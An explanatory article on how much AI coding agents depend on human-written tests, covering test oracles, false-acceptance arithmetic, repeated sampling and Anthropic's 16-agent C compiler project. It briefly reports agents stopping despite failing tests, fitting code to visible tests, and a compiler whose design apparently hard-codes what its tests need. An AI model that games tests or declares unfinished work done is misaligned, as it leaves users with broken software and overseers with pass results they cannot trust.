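# How much AI-built software depends on human-written tests

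## What does a test suite do for a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results in a loop. The model itself only continues text, so the software around it runs the commands it writes and feeds the output back in. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Willison gives Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI as examples. People have also used teams of agents to write large programs, such as compilers and version-control tools, with little human help during the run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports building a 100,000-line compiler this way with 16 agents, and spending most of the effort on the tests, environment and feedback around the agents.

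A test is a small program that runs the software on one input and passes or fails depending on the result. A test suite is the collection of tests for a program. Programmers wrote test suites long before there were agents, largely to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. An agent working alone depends on its test suite more than a human programmer does, because nobody reads its code as it works. If people wrote the suite, they had already worked out and written down some of what the agent seems to have worked out itself.

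### The loop

Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a fairly simple process. The software around the model first gives it a list of tools, such as one that runs terminal commands. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The software extracts the request, executes it and adds the result to the conversation. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the entire conversation each time.

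Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests for one file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and the tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports the fix in a message that contains no tool request, which ends the loop. Anthropic calls each round trip from tool request to result a turn.

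This loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not any tests have passed.

### A test for leap years

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of research on using language models to check software, take a leap-year function as their running example, and it is small enough to show everything at once. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that years dividing by 100 are not leap years unless they also divide by 400. Here is a wrong attempt in the programming language Python, where `%` gives the remainder after division:

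```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

And here is a weak suite. Each `assert` line raises an error if the comparison in it is false.

```python
assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
assert is_leap_year(2024) == True
```

The wrong function passes both tests. A better suite adds two lines:

```python
assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
assert is_leap_year(2000) == True
```

Now the function fails, because 1900 is divisible by 4. An agent that reads this failure might change the second line of the function to `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. When it runs the suite again, the test for 1900 passes, but the edit has caused a regression, because the test for 2000 passed before and now fails. The agent edits the line again, to `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, and all four tests pass. The weak suite would not have prompted either edit,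 because the first version of the function passed it.

(Any current model would probably write the correct version straight away, because the rule is in countless textbooks. The example matters for programs with thousands of exceptions that are not.)

Between the years 1 and 9999, the wrong function and the correct one give different answers for only 75 years. A tester who picked years at random would need about 130 tries on average to hit one of them, but whoever wrote the line about 1900 knew which kind of year to check.

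A function that returns `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` still passes all four tests in the better suite, even though it gets 2100 wrong. An exercise on the programming site Invent with Python includes an assertion for 2100 that would catch this error, but a function with a longer list of special cases could pass that too. No finite list of tests rules out every wrong program. Testers can estimate how many wrong programs a suite lets through by deliberately adding faults and measuring the share it catches, called the mutation score.

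### What counts as correct, and where it comes from

The sentence about 4, 100 and 400 is a specification, which is a statement in prose or formal language of what the software should do. It covers every year, but nobody can run a prose sentence against a program. A test checks one instance of the specification, and a machine can run it quickly. A reference implementation is an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct, and it can answer any input. Python's calendar module includes a leap-year function, so an agent could run its own function and Python's on every year from 1 to 9999 and compare the answers. This method, called differential testing, would find all 75 disagreements without anyone having to think of testing 1900.

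A task's written instructions and its expected results may not agree. ASOS's *Leap years*, a practice exercise for programmers, states the rule correctly but reverses the expected results for two years, listing 2000 as false and 1900 as true. An agent could match those results only by breaking the stated rule.

Reference implementations can also depart from the rule, sometimes on purpose. Microsoft explains in *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* that Excel copied this error from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, so that people could move their worksheets to Excel. Correcting it now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. The correct behavior for a replacement for Excel is therefore to treat 1900 as a leap year.

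An oracle is anything used to determine whether an output is right. It can be a test suite, a reference implementation or a person. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* allows an oracle to be an existing system, other software, a user manual or somebody's specialised knowledge, "but should not be the code" under test, which would match its own output even if that output was wrong.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden and defines it mathematically. An oracle D is a partial function that takes a record *a* of what the tester did and how the program responded, and returns true or false, but only for some such records. The paper compares D with an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always returns the right verdict. D is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour (D(a) implies G(a))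 and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour (G(a) implies D(a)).

These definitions separate two ways a suite can go wrong. The weak leap-year suite gives two correct verdicts but none on 1900, while the list in the ASOS exercise gives the wrong verdict on 1900. More tests would help with the gap in the weak suite, but they wouldn't fix the bad entry in the list, which somebody has to notice and correct.

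A coding agent also needs something to run the tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "agentic harness" for the layer that gives the model its tools, while testers use "test harness" for the environment in which tests run. In agent-built projects the two tend to merge, and the harness is the scripts and environment that start the agents, run the tests and report results to them. Small details of the harness can determine whether the tests run at all. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed eight times to start a project's tests because it kept using a standard command instead of the project's own script, with which all 31 tests passed.

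The harness determines which tests the agent can use. The agent can run visible tests while it works, but it never sees held-out tests, which are used only to grade the finished program. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how well agents speed up existing programs, uses both. During the run, the agent can call a public test any number of times, typically on two inputs. Afterwards, a private verifier runs the program on typically four inputs, including some the agent has not seen.

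A test is "held-out" if the agent cannot access it while solving the task, even if the test is public. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), for example, publishes its full suite and still counts the tests as hidden. Hidden tests can also become visible later. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a method for building AI agents against tests, has a production mode that makes failing hidden tests visible and then rebuilds the agent.

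### Goal, next fault, stopping point

A coding agent uses a test suite to determine its goal, find the next fault, and decide when to stop.

A test suite can give a coding agent a definite goal. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls coding agents "brute force tools" that work well when someone can reduce the problem to a clear goal and a set of tools for iterating towards it. "Make these four assertions pass" is clear in a way that "write a good calendar library" is not. Tests also give the agent information before it changes anything. In *First run the tests*, Willison starts work on an existing project by having the agent run the suite, which shows it how to run the checks and roughly how big the project is. Agents asked about an existing feature will often find and read its tests. Where no textbook rule exists, the tests may be the fullest description of the program that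 the agent has.

Once the agent is working, a failing test narrows the search. The failure on 1900 comes with an input, an expected answer and a wrong answer, which together are almost enough to identify the missing clause. In a large program, the agent can follow a failing test to the code it exercises and ignore the rest. But clear test results don't always lead to progress. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* also describes an agent that had such results and still ran one set of tests 22 times and another test 18 times, with no edit in between, until it ran out of steps.

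A test suite helps a coding agent determine when to stop, which is the function people most easily overlook. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, warns that without a check to run, "looks done" is the only signal the agent has. A user can install a script that blocks the agent from finishing until the tests pass, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. Without such a script, an agent can stop while a test is still failing. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has separate labels for runs that ended after a successful check, runs that ended with no verification, and runs in which the agent dismissed or ignored a failing test. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an AI-written operating system, describes a false pass as the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it.

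An agent that can't see test results has to judge for itself whether it is finished. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests from the projects' developers graded every step, and the agent never learned the result. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains.

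Part of that drop is arithmetic, since twenty independent requests at 95% each would all succeed only about 36% of the time. Agents also declared a request done once their own tests passed. When those tests missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When models were asked to accept or reject a finished implementation, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

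Cuadron and Gupta then supplied the missing signal from outside. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance at repair. Chain completion rose modestly, from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also raised the share of chains left with a broken test by 3 to 9 percentage points. The bare message indicates that the work isn't finished but not where the fault is, and with it agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When the message also named the failing test, they repaired between a quarter and a half.

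### Who decides

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending a verdict on a program. They call this the source of the verdict's authority and distinguish it from the mechanism that computes a pass or a fail. The distinction is conceptual, and they don't claim to have measured which sources produce fewer errors. The code doesn't show the source, since the line `assert is_leap_year(1900) == False` looks the same whether a person took it from the calendar rule, a tool recorded it from the program's present behaviour, or an agent wrote it from its own understanding of the task.

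Researchers describe existing tests in different ways. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, treat a project's human-written suite as a reflection of what its developers intended, and warn that tests an agent writes during the run can contain its own wrong assumptions. Mughal and Bilal group existing tests with the code itself, because the systems in their review use such tests as a record of what the code currently does. Either description can fit when an agent maintains an old program. The case is clearer when agents write a new program against inherited tests, which people wrote before the project began and for another purpose. Those tests were not based on the new code, so what a pass shows depends on the judgement of the people who wrote them.

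That judgement sometimes requires more than looking up a fact. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that software has a single true oracle, since engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. Excel's developers, for example, chose compatibility over a correct calendar. An agent building a replacement could not learn of that choice from its own code, however many versions of its leap-year function it tried. It would have to learn of it from the model's training, a test, a document, or Excel itself, all of which originate with people.

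When people call a software project autonomous, they usually mean that agents wrote the code without anyone stepping in. A human may still have decided what counts as correct.

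## Why does repeated trial work with strong tests and fail with weak ones?

Most programs must do far more than a leap-year function. Suppose a program needs 20 separate behaviours, and an agent independently gets each one right half the time. The chance of getting all 20 right in one attempt is (1/2)^20, so an agent that rewrote the whole program each time would need 1,048,576 attempts on average.

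Now suppose each behaviour has its own test. The agent works on the first behaviour until its test passes, which takes two tries on average, and then goes on to the next. It finishes after about 40 tries. If it instead redoes everything that still fails in each round, it needs fewer than six rounds on average. (Separate tests also let several agents work at once, as they did on the C compiler.)

A single pass-or-fail test for all 20 behaviours together wouldn't help much. The agent could stop once the test passed, but it would still need about a million attempts to get there. Separate results for each behaviour reduce the number of attempts because they let the agent keep what already works.

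Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the same idea to a puzzle. Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that errs once in a thousand moves will almost certainly fail somewhere. They gave each move to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. The system made all the moves without an error. In their analysis, the cost of the model calls grows only slightly faster than the number of moves in the puzzle when each call handles one move, but it grows exponentially as each call handles more moves.

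Their check was a vote, which needs no oracle, and their prompt contained a correct strategy for the puzzle. Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one and answers are short enough to match exactly. Two attempts at a large program will almost never match line for line, so software needs some other check.

### Keeping what works

The figure of 40 tries assumes that a fix never breaks anything else. Let r be the chance that an edit breaks a behaviour that already worked. If the harness reruns all the earlier tests after each edit and discards any edit that fails one, a try succeeds with probability ½(1 − r), and the total becomes 40/(1 − r). Without those regression tests, the agent still finishes in about 40 tries, but the chance that none of the last 19 fixes broke anything is (1 − r)^19.

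*TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for numerical computing, gives some idea of r. Between 16% and 37% of the patches its agents applied broke at least one existing test. With those values, using regression tests raises the number of tries from 40 to between 48 and 63. Without them, the chance of ending up with an undamaged program is at best 4%. These estimates are crude because one patch in the benchmark may do much more than fix one behaviour, but the two results are so different that the exact value of r hardly matters. Newer models didn't always break existing tests less often. Codex 5.4 broke them more often than Codex 5.3, although it solved more tasks.

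Damage also makes later work harder. When Cuadron and Gupta had agents work through 20 requests without feedback, agents broke a passing test while handling a later request in 23% to 43% of runs, depending on the model. The test was usually for something the agent had built earlier. Only 14% to 33% of failing tests passed again. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of requests when no earlier request had failed, but on 61% when three or more had.

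Agents had trouble because of test failures inherited from earlier work, which they rarely repaired, rather than because of the general quality of their code. Cuadron and Gupta found that when all the earlier work had passed its tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code, within four percentage points for every model. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) also found that agent-written code that kept earlier tests passing was as good a starting point as the developers' own.

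### How much a pass is worth

So far we have assumed perfect tests. With real test suites, some wrong programs pass. The false acceptance rate, f, is the fraction of wrong programs that pass.

Take 1,000 attempts by an agent that is right 5% of the time. Fifty attempts are correct, and assume for now that they all pass. Of the 950 wrong ones, a suite with f = 0.10 accepts 95. So 145 programs pass, and only 50 of them, or 34%, are correct. With f = 0.01, the suite accepts about ten wrong programs instead of 95, and 84% of the programs that pass are correct. In general, if an attempt is correct with probability p,

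P(correct, given a pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) f).

A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f. For a program from the agent above, the odds start at 1 to 19, so a pass raises them to 10 to 19 with the first suite and 100 to 19 with the second.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More computing makes it more likely that something passes, but if the attempts are independent, whatever passes is no more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a correct program after N attempts, if one picks at random among those that pass. It is the probability above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single attempt passes. For p = 0.05, this works out as follows:

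| Attempts | f = 0.10 | f = 0.01 | f = 0 (perfect tests) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 27% | 39% | 40% |
| 30 | 34% | 71% | 79% |
| 100 | 34% | 84% | 99% |

After ten attempts, the suite with f = 0.01 looks almost as good as a perfect one. After a hundred, it is 15 points behind, and the gap never closes. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that results with little computing generally can't be used to predict results with a lot, because checkers that look identical early on can have very different ceilings.

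Weak suites also end the search sooner, which makes them look better if suites are judged by how quickly the tests pass. An agent that stops at its first pass needs 20 attempts on average with perfect tests, 17 with f = 0.01 and 7 with f = 0.10.

Splitting the problem also raises the maximum chance that the final program is correct. If each of the 20 behaviours in the earlier example, which come out right half the time, has its own test with f = 0.01, all 20 are correct at the end with probability (1/1.01)^20, or 82%. A single test of the whole program with the same f would accept about 10,000 wrong programs for every correct one, because correct attempts are so rare. But splitting isn't enough when the tests are very weak. With f = 0.10 for each behaviour, the finished program passes every test but is fully correct only 15% of the time.

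### What happened when people tried it

Researchers building automatic bug-fixing tools ran into this problem well before they had language models. Early tools such as GenProg searched through variants of a faulty program until one passed the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Long and Rinard of two such tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. In terms of the formula, p was tiny, so most of the patches that passed even a decent suite were wrong. When the tools stopped at an early passing patch, they found fewer correct repairs if they had a larger space to search.

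Language models raised p enough to make the method attractive again. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source projects with tests for the fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek solved more issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the price.

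Repeated trial helped much less when no test could pick out the right answer. On mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. But the best method for choosing among those answers, out of majority voting and scoring by another model, selected a correct one for only 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000.

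The SWE-bench figures count an issue as solved if the patch passes the project's tests, but these tests miss some faulty patches. *Probe to Generate* (2026), a study of such tests, gives an example from the web framework Django. A fix changed the output of a function called `escape()`, which also affected another function, `urlize()`. The developers' test checked only `escape()`, so a patch that left `urlize()` broken still passed.

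*SWE-ABS* (2026) looked systematically for gaps in existing tests. It added tests for code that a patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. Wu and colleagues report that stronger tests of this sort rejected 2,184 of 11,041 SWE-bench patches that had previously passed (about 20%). They also warn that extra tests can reject valid alternatives, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

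That 20% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong patches that pass. Calculating either from the other requires knowing p.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much weak tests limit repeated trial. The researchers accepted programs that passed the tests from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and then graded them with the much larger test suite of HumanEval+. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Passing programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, a program that had passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could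 have made them as accurate as GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues then counted accepting a wrong program as a loss four times as large as the gain from accepting a correct one. With that weighting, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even if computing was free. The formula implies that extra attempts on a single task don't change the chance that a passing program is correct. Over a set of tasks, however, the easy ones pass early, and the later attempts all go to the hard ones, where a pass is less likely to be correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, their figures put p at 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones, with f = 0.25. By the formula, a pass is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

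### f depends on who wrote the code

Iyengar's results from 17 models on HumanEval suggest that f depends on the model that wrote the programs as well as on the test suite. The same tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model's mistakes are subtler, so a basic test is less likely to catch them.

This and what Stroebl and colleagues found can both be true, though they look like opposites. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.10 and f = 0.015, and a strong one has p = 0.90 and f = 0.31 (the values of p are made up). A program that passes is then correct 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's wrong programs pass far more often, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

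Subtracting a test suite's mutation score from one gives an estimate of f, but only for mistakes similar to the faults the tester planted. If those faults are cruder than the mistakes a current model makes, the estimate will be too low. A suite that was good enough for an older model therefore needs to be measured again when a new one replaces it.

A small test suite can let most wrong programs through. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), a single test accepted about 80% to 86% of the wrong solutions that two small models wrote for programming-contest problems. With p = 0.05, passing such a test raises the chance that a program is correct from 5% to about 6%. More tests help if they catch mistakes that the first ones miss. They help much less if the tests and the code reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. *Verification Trap* (2026) found that this is a particular risk when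 agents write both.

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a more targeted approach, in which an agent searches for valid inputs that make competing programs give different outputs. One such input exposed a wrong solution that had passed the benchmark's whole test suite. When two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is usually wrong, but another check is needed to tell which.

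### Where the simple model fails

The model assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is badly wrong for hard problems. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from each problem's measured success rate is only 61%, because Llama almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with other models. The chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but a few very hard problems make the average failure rate fall more slowly.

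The same thing can happen inside one program. If 19 of the 20 behaviours come out right half the time but the last does so once in a thousand tries, the expected total is 1,038 tries instead of 40, and nearly all of them go to that one behaviour. Switching models may not help, since models tend to fail on the same problems. In SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues, Iyengar found 26 out of 500 that none of the 175 submitted systems had solved.

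Agents also differ from the model because they don't start from scratch each time. The details of each failure raise p for the next attempt, so an agent can fix something in three tries that independent attempts might not get right in a hundred. The same information can raise f if the agent adjusts the program to fit the tests it can see, as in the leap-year function with a special case for 1900. Experiments that hide the tests can measure how often this happens.

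Another assumption was that every correct program passes. If a suite rejects some correct programs at random, the agent needs more attempts but can still succeed. A wrong expected answer, like the one for 1900 in the ASOS exercise, is worse because every correct program fails the test.

Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether checks that reject every correct solution occur in practice, but mistakes in checks are common. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark in which agents revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model.

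The same benchmark shows that weak tests don't always lead to bad programs. One task asked for a program to solve equations, but its check accepted a minimal program that didn't solve them. The three strongest models still wrote real solvers, between 477 and 1,560 lines long, even though the check didn't require them to.

Weak tests do less harm when the model is stronger, at least for small pieces of work. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested in 2026 completed 66% to 84% of the requests in their chains. If 80% of attempts are correct (p = 0.8), then an attempt that passes is correct 98% of the time, even if the test also passes 10% of wrong attempts (f = 0.10). But people also give stronger models larger programs to write. Suppose a program has a hundred independent behaviours, each with its own test, and p is still 0.8. If every test passes, the chance that the whole program is correct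 is about 8% with f = 0.10 and 78% with f = 0.01.

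## What did people supply to the agents that wrote a C compiler?

A C compiler translates C programs into instructions that a processor can execute. It has far more than a hundred behaviours, and one wrong translation can make a correct program give wrong answers without warning. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents running the model Claude Opus 4.6 had written one in two weeks.

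The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in model fees. Their compiler could build a bootable copy of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also build the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" from GCC, a free compiler in development since 1987.

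No human wrote any of the compiler's code. According to the only human-written paragraph in *Claude's C Compiler*, Anthropic's introduction to the published code, a person guided the work by "writing test cases that Claude was told to pass", but never helped debug the code or gave feedback on its quality. The agents had no internet access, but they had a great deal of material that people had made, some of it decades earlier and some during the run.

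### How the agents divided the work

A short script started a new session whenever the last one ended. The script had no stopping condition, although one agent accidentally ended its own run by shutting down the program that was running the script. Each agent edited its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared copy. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second one to pick another.

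No agent managed the others. Carlini gave a few of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster or criticising its design. The others chose their own work, usually what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. When agents have a test suite to run, that problem is often a failing test, so whoever chose the tests had a lot of influence over what the agents did.

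### The tests and the harness

Carlini wanted the checks to be nearly perfect, because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Some checks already existed in large test suites that compiler developers had written for their own use, such as the tests described in GCC's *C Language Testsuites*. Carlini had to find good suites and connect them to the harness. Open-source programs such as SQLite needed more preparation, so Carlini wrote scripts to build them and checkers for the results.

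Carlini also watched for mistakes the agents were making and designed new tests to catch them. Those tests gave the agents human feedback, even without direct messages, so "without human intervention" is a little misleading as a description of the project. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter making much the same point, that a human engineer still had to "constantly redesign tests".

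Near the end of the project, new features started to break old ones frequently. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration, which runs the tests on each change, and stricter rules to keep out changes that broke existing code. These are the regression tests from the calculation with 20 behaviours, where a program was very unlikely to stay undamaged without them. The agents could presumably have built such a system themselves, but Carlini saw the need for it.

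Work also went into formatting the test results for a language model, which has to read everything the harness prints. Thousands of useless lines leave less room for the problem itself, so the harness printed a few lines at most and saved the details to a file. The log put the word ERROR and the reason for the error on the same line, so that an agent could find both with one text search. Carlini also recommends calculating summary statistics in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to.

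Claude also can't tell how much time is passing, and would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped it. So the harness had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so a new failure had to be a regression rather than a test it hadn't run before. Different agents got different samples. If 16 agents each run an independent 10% of the tests, each test has an 81% chance of being in at least one sample. With 1% samples, the chance is only 15%, so the fast option couldn't replace full runs.

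### GCC as an oracle for the Linux kernel

While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Because compiling the kernel is one giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

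Carlini solved this with a new harness that used GCC, which can already compile the kernel correctly. It worked roughly like this:

1. The harness chooses most of the kernel's files at random and compiles them with GCC. It compiles the remaining files with the new compiler.
2. It combines all the compiled files into one kernel and checks whether that kernel works.
3. If the kernel works, the bug isn't in the files that the new compiler handled, and the agent can try a different selection.
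4. If the kernel fails, the harness recompiles some of those files with GCC and checks again. If the kernel now works, the trouble was in the files that moved to GCC. If it still fails, at least some of the trouble is in the files that didn't move.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison of the two compilers, counts 2,844 C files in a standard x86 configuration of Linux 6.9. Suppose, for illustration, that the new compiler gets 30 of them wrong. A kernel built entirely with the new compiler will fail every time, without showing which files caused the failure. But a random batch of 100 files contains about one bad file on average, and about a third of batches contain none. If a batch has exactly one bad file, repeatedly halving the batch will find it in about seven more builds. Another agent with a different random batch will usually find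 a different bad file, so all 16 agents have work to do again.

The harness used GCC to supply parts of the kernel that were almost certainly good, so the fault had to be in the rest. This gave separate pass-or-fail results for small groups of files instead of one result for the whole kernel. It differs from ordinary differential testing because the new compiler didn't need to produce the same instructions as GCC, and two correct compilers rarely would. The method also depends on a convention that people wrote down long ago for how compiled files pass values to each other. Without it, a kernel built with two compilers could fail even if both were correct.

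Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. To find these pairs, Carlini also needed delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only the parts that cause the failure are left.

### Who made what

Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch that would optimise its output, work like GCC, compile the Linux kernel and support several kinds of processor. Carlini also made a few design decisions, such as having the compiler translate each program into SSA, an intermediate form that makes optimisation easier. Carlini reports leaving the details to the agents.

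The agents also drew on knowledge of existing compilers from their model's training. Chris Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, considers it clear that the training data contained the code of GCC and LLVM, a compiler project that Lattner started, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of both into Rust. In The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a veteran compiler writer searched for some of the new compiler's comments and found no matches in existing code. That rules out simple copying of those passages, but a translation into another language could easily have new comments. Carlini's term "clean-room implementation" is accurate only for the two weeks of the run, because the model had already been trained on many compilers.

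| What the project used or produced | Who made it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCC, as an oracle and as a substitute for missing parts | GCC's developers | Before the project |
| Compiler test suites | Compiler developers | Before the project |
| Linux, SQLite, Redis and other programs to compile | Their own developers | Before the project |
| Compiler code in the training data | Mostly the developers of existing compilers | Before the project |
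| The goal and a few design decisions | Carlini | At the start |
| Build scripts, checkers, extra tests, continuous integration, the kernel harness | Carlini | For the project, partly during the run |
| The compiler's code, its documentation, the choice of most tasks | The agents | During the run |

Carlini says most of the effort went into the environment around the agents but doesn't give the number of hours people spent, and neither does Anthropic's introduction to the code or InfoQ's report. The $20,000 covers only the model. Carlini calls this a fraction of what it would cost to write the compiler personally, which is surely true, but a full comparison would include the researcher's time on the harness. The prompts aren't public either. The Shape of Code guesses that they specified the connections between the compiler's parts in detail, which is hard to reconcile with Carlini's account.

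### What the compiler couldn't do

When a PC starts Linux, it first runs a small piece of code in an old 16-bit mode. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes. The compiler therefore called GCC for that step on x86, which Carlini describes as cheating. The demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces into one program; the agents' own versions of these tools still had bugs.

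Carlini also reports that the compiler couldn't build every project and that, even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower code than GCC with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because fixes and new features kept breaking what already worked.

The agents did get further with some of them, and the published version uses its own assembler and linker by default. Anthropic lists programs that pass their own test suites when built with the compiler, including the database PostgreSQL, which passes all 237 of its regression tests. FFmpeg passes 7,331 tests on each of two kinds of processor. PostgreSQL's developers wrote their tests to check a database, but a faulty compiler can make a correct database fail them, so the tests also work as inherited tests for a compiler. The human-written paragraph still advises against using the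 compiler, because nobody has validated any of it for correctness.

Outside testers soon found problems. In *CCC vs GCC*, the new compiler compiled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. This may not contradict Carlini's result, because that demonstration used GCC's assembler, while the tester's copy appears to have used the agents' own. The errors came from faulty linker instructions in the files the assembler produced.

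The same tester built SQLite with both compilers. SQLite built with the new compiler gave correct answers, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC took 2 hours and 6 minutes, or about 737 times as long. A single query took up about 98% of that time, and the rest of the benchmark was roughly ten times slower than with GCC.

The query ran 158,000 times slower than in GCC's version of SQLite, which finished it in 0.047 seconds. The tester attributes this to about a billion steps, each several times slower than it should be. That can't be the whole explanation, because slowing every step by some factor slows the whole query by only the same factor, and 0.047 seconds is too short for a billion steps. More likely, the two copies of SQLite carried out the query in different ways. A compiler error may have changed the amount of work but not the answer, in which case a test that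 compares only answers would not catch it.

The Shape of Code found a similar gap. The compiler contains code for a standard optimisation that avoids calculating the same expression twice, but in a few trials the machine code it generated showed no sign of that optimisation. The compiled program's output is the same either way, so an ordinary test passes.

The new compiler also handled broken programs poorly. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, an independent test, found that it matched GCC on a wide range of valid programs, including ones with rarely used features and difficult decimal arithmetic. But it rejected only two of six programs with deliberate mistakes, while GCC flagged all six. It accepted `int x = "hello"`, which stores text in a variable meant for a whole number, without a warning.

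The Shape of Code attributes the compiler's failure to reject some invalid programs to the training data, since most published source code compiles. The tests may also contribute. Each end-to-end test in the published project consists of a C program and its expected output, and the harness compiles the program, runs it and compares the results. A test in this format can't require the compiler to reject a program. The Shape of Code suggests adding a free collection of tests for the C standard's 80 clauses on such errors.

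### Did the agents build for the tests?

Lattner's stronger criticism is that several design choices look like attempts to pass tests instead of general solutions. Lattner gives three examples. One part of the optimiser reads the compiler's output back in as text, when it should work on a structured form of the program. The parser, which works out the structure of the source code, recovers badly from errors. The compiler also appears to have what its tests need written directly into it, instead of processing the system's header files, the shared declarations that nearly every C program relies on. Lattner regards the last as the big problem and expects the compiler not to work well much beyond its test suite.

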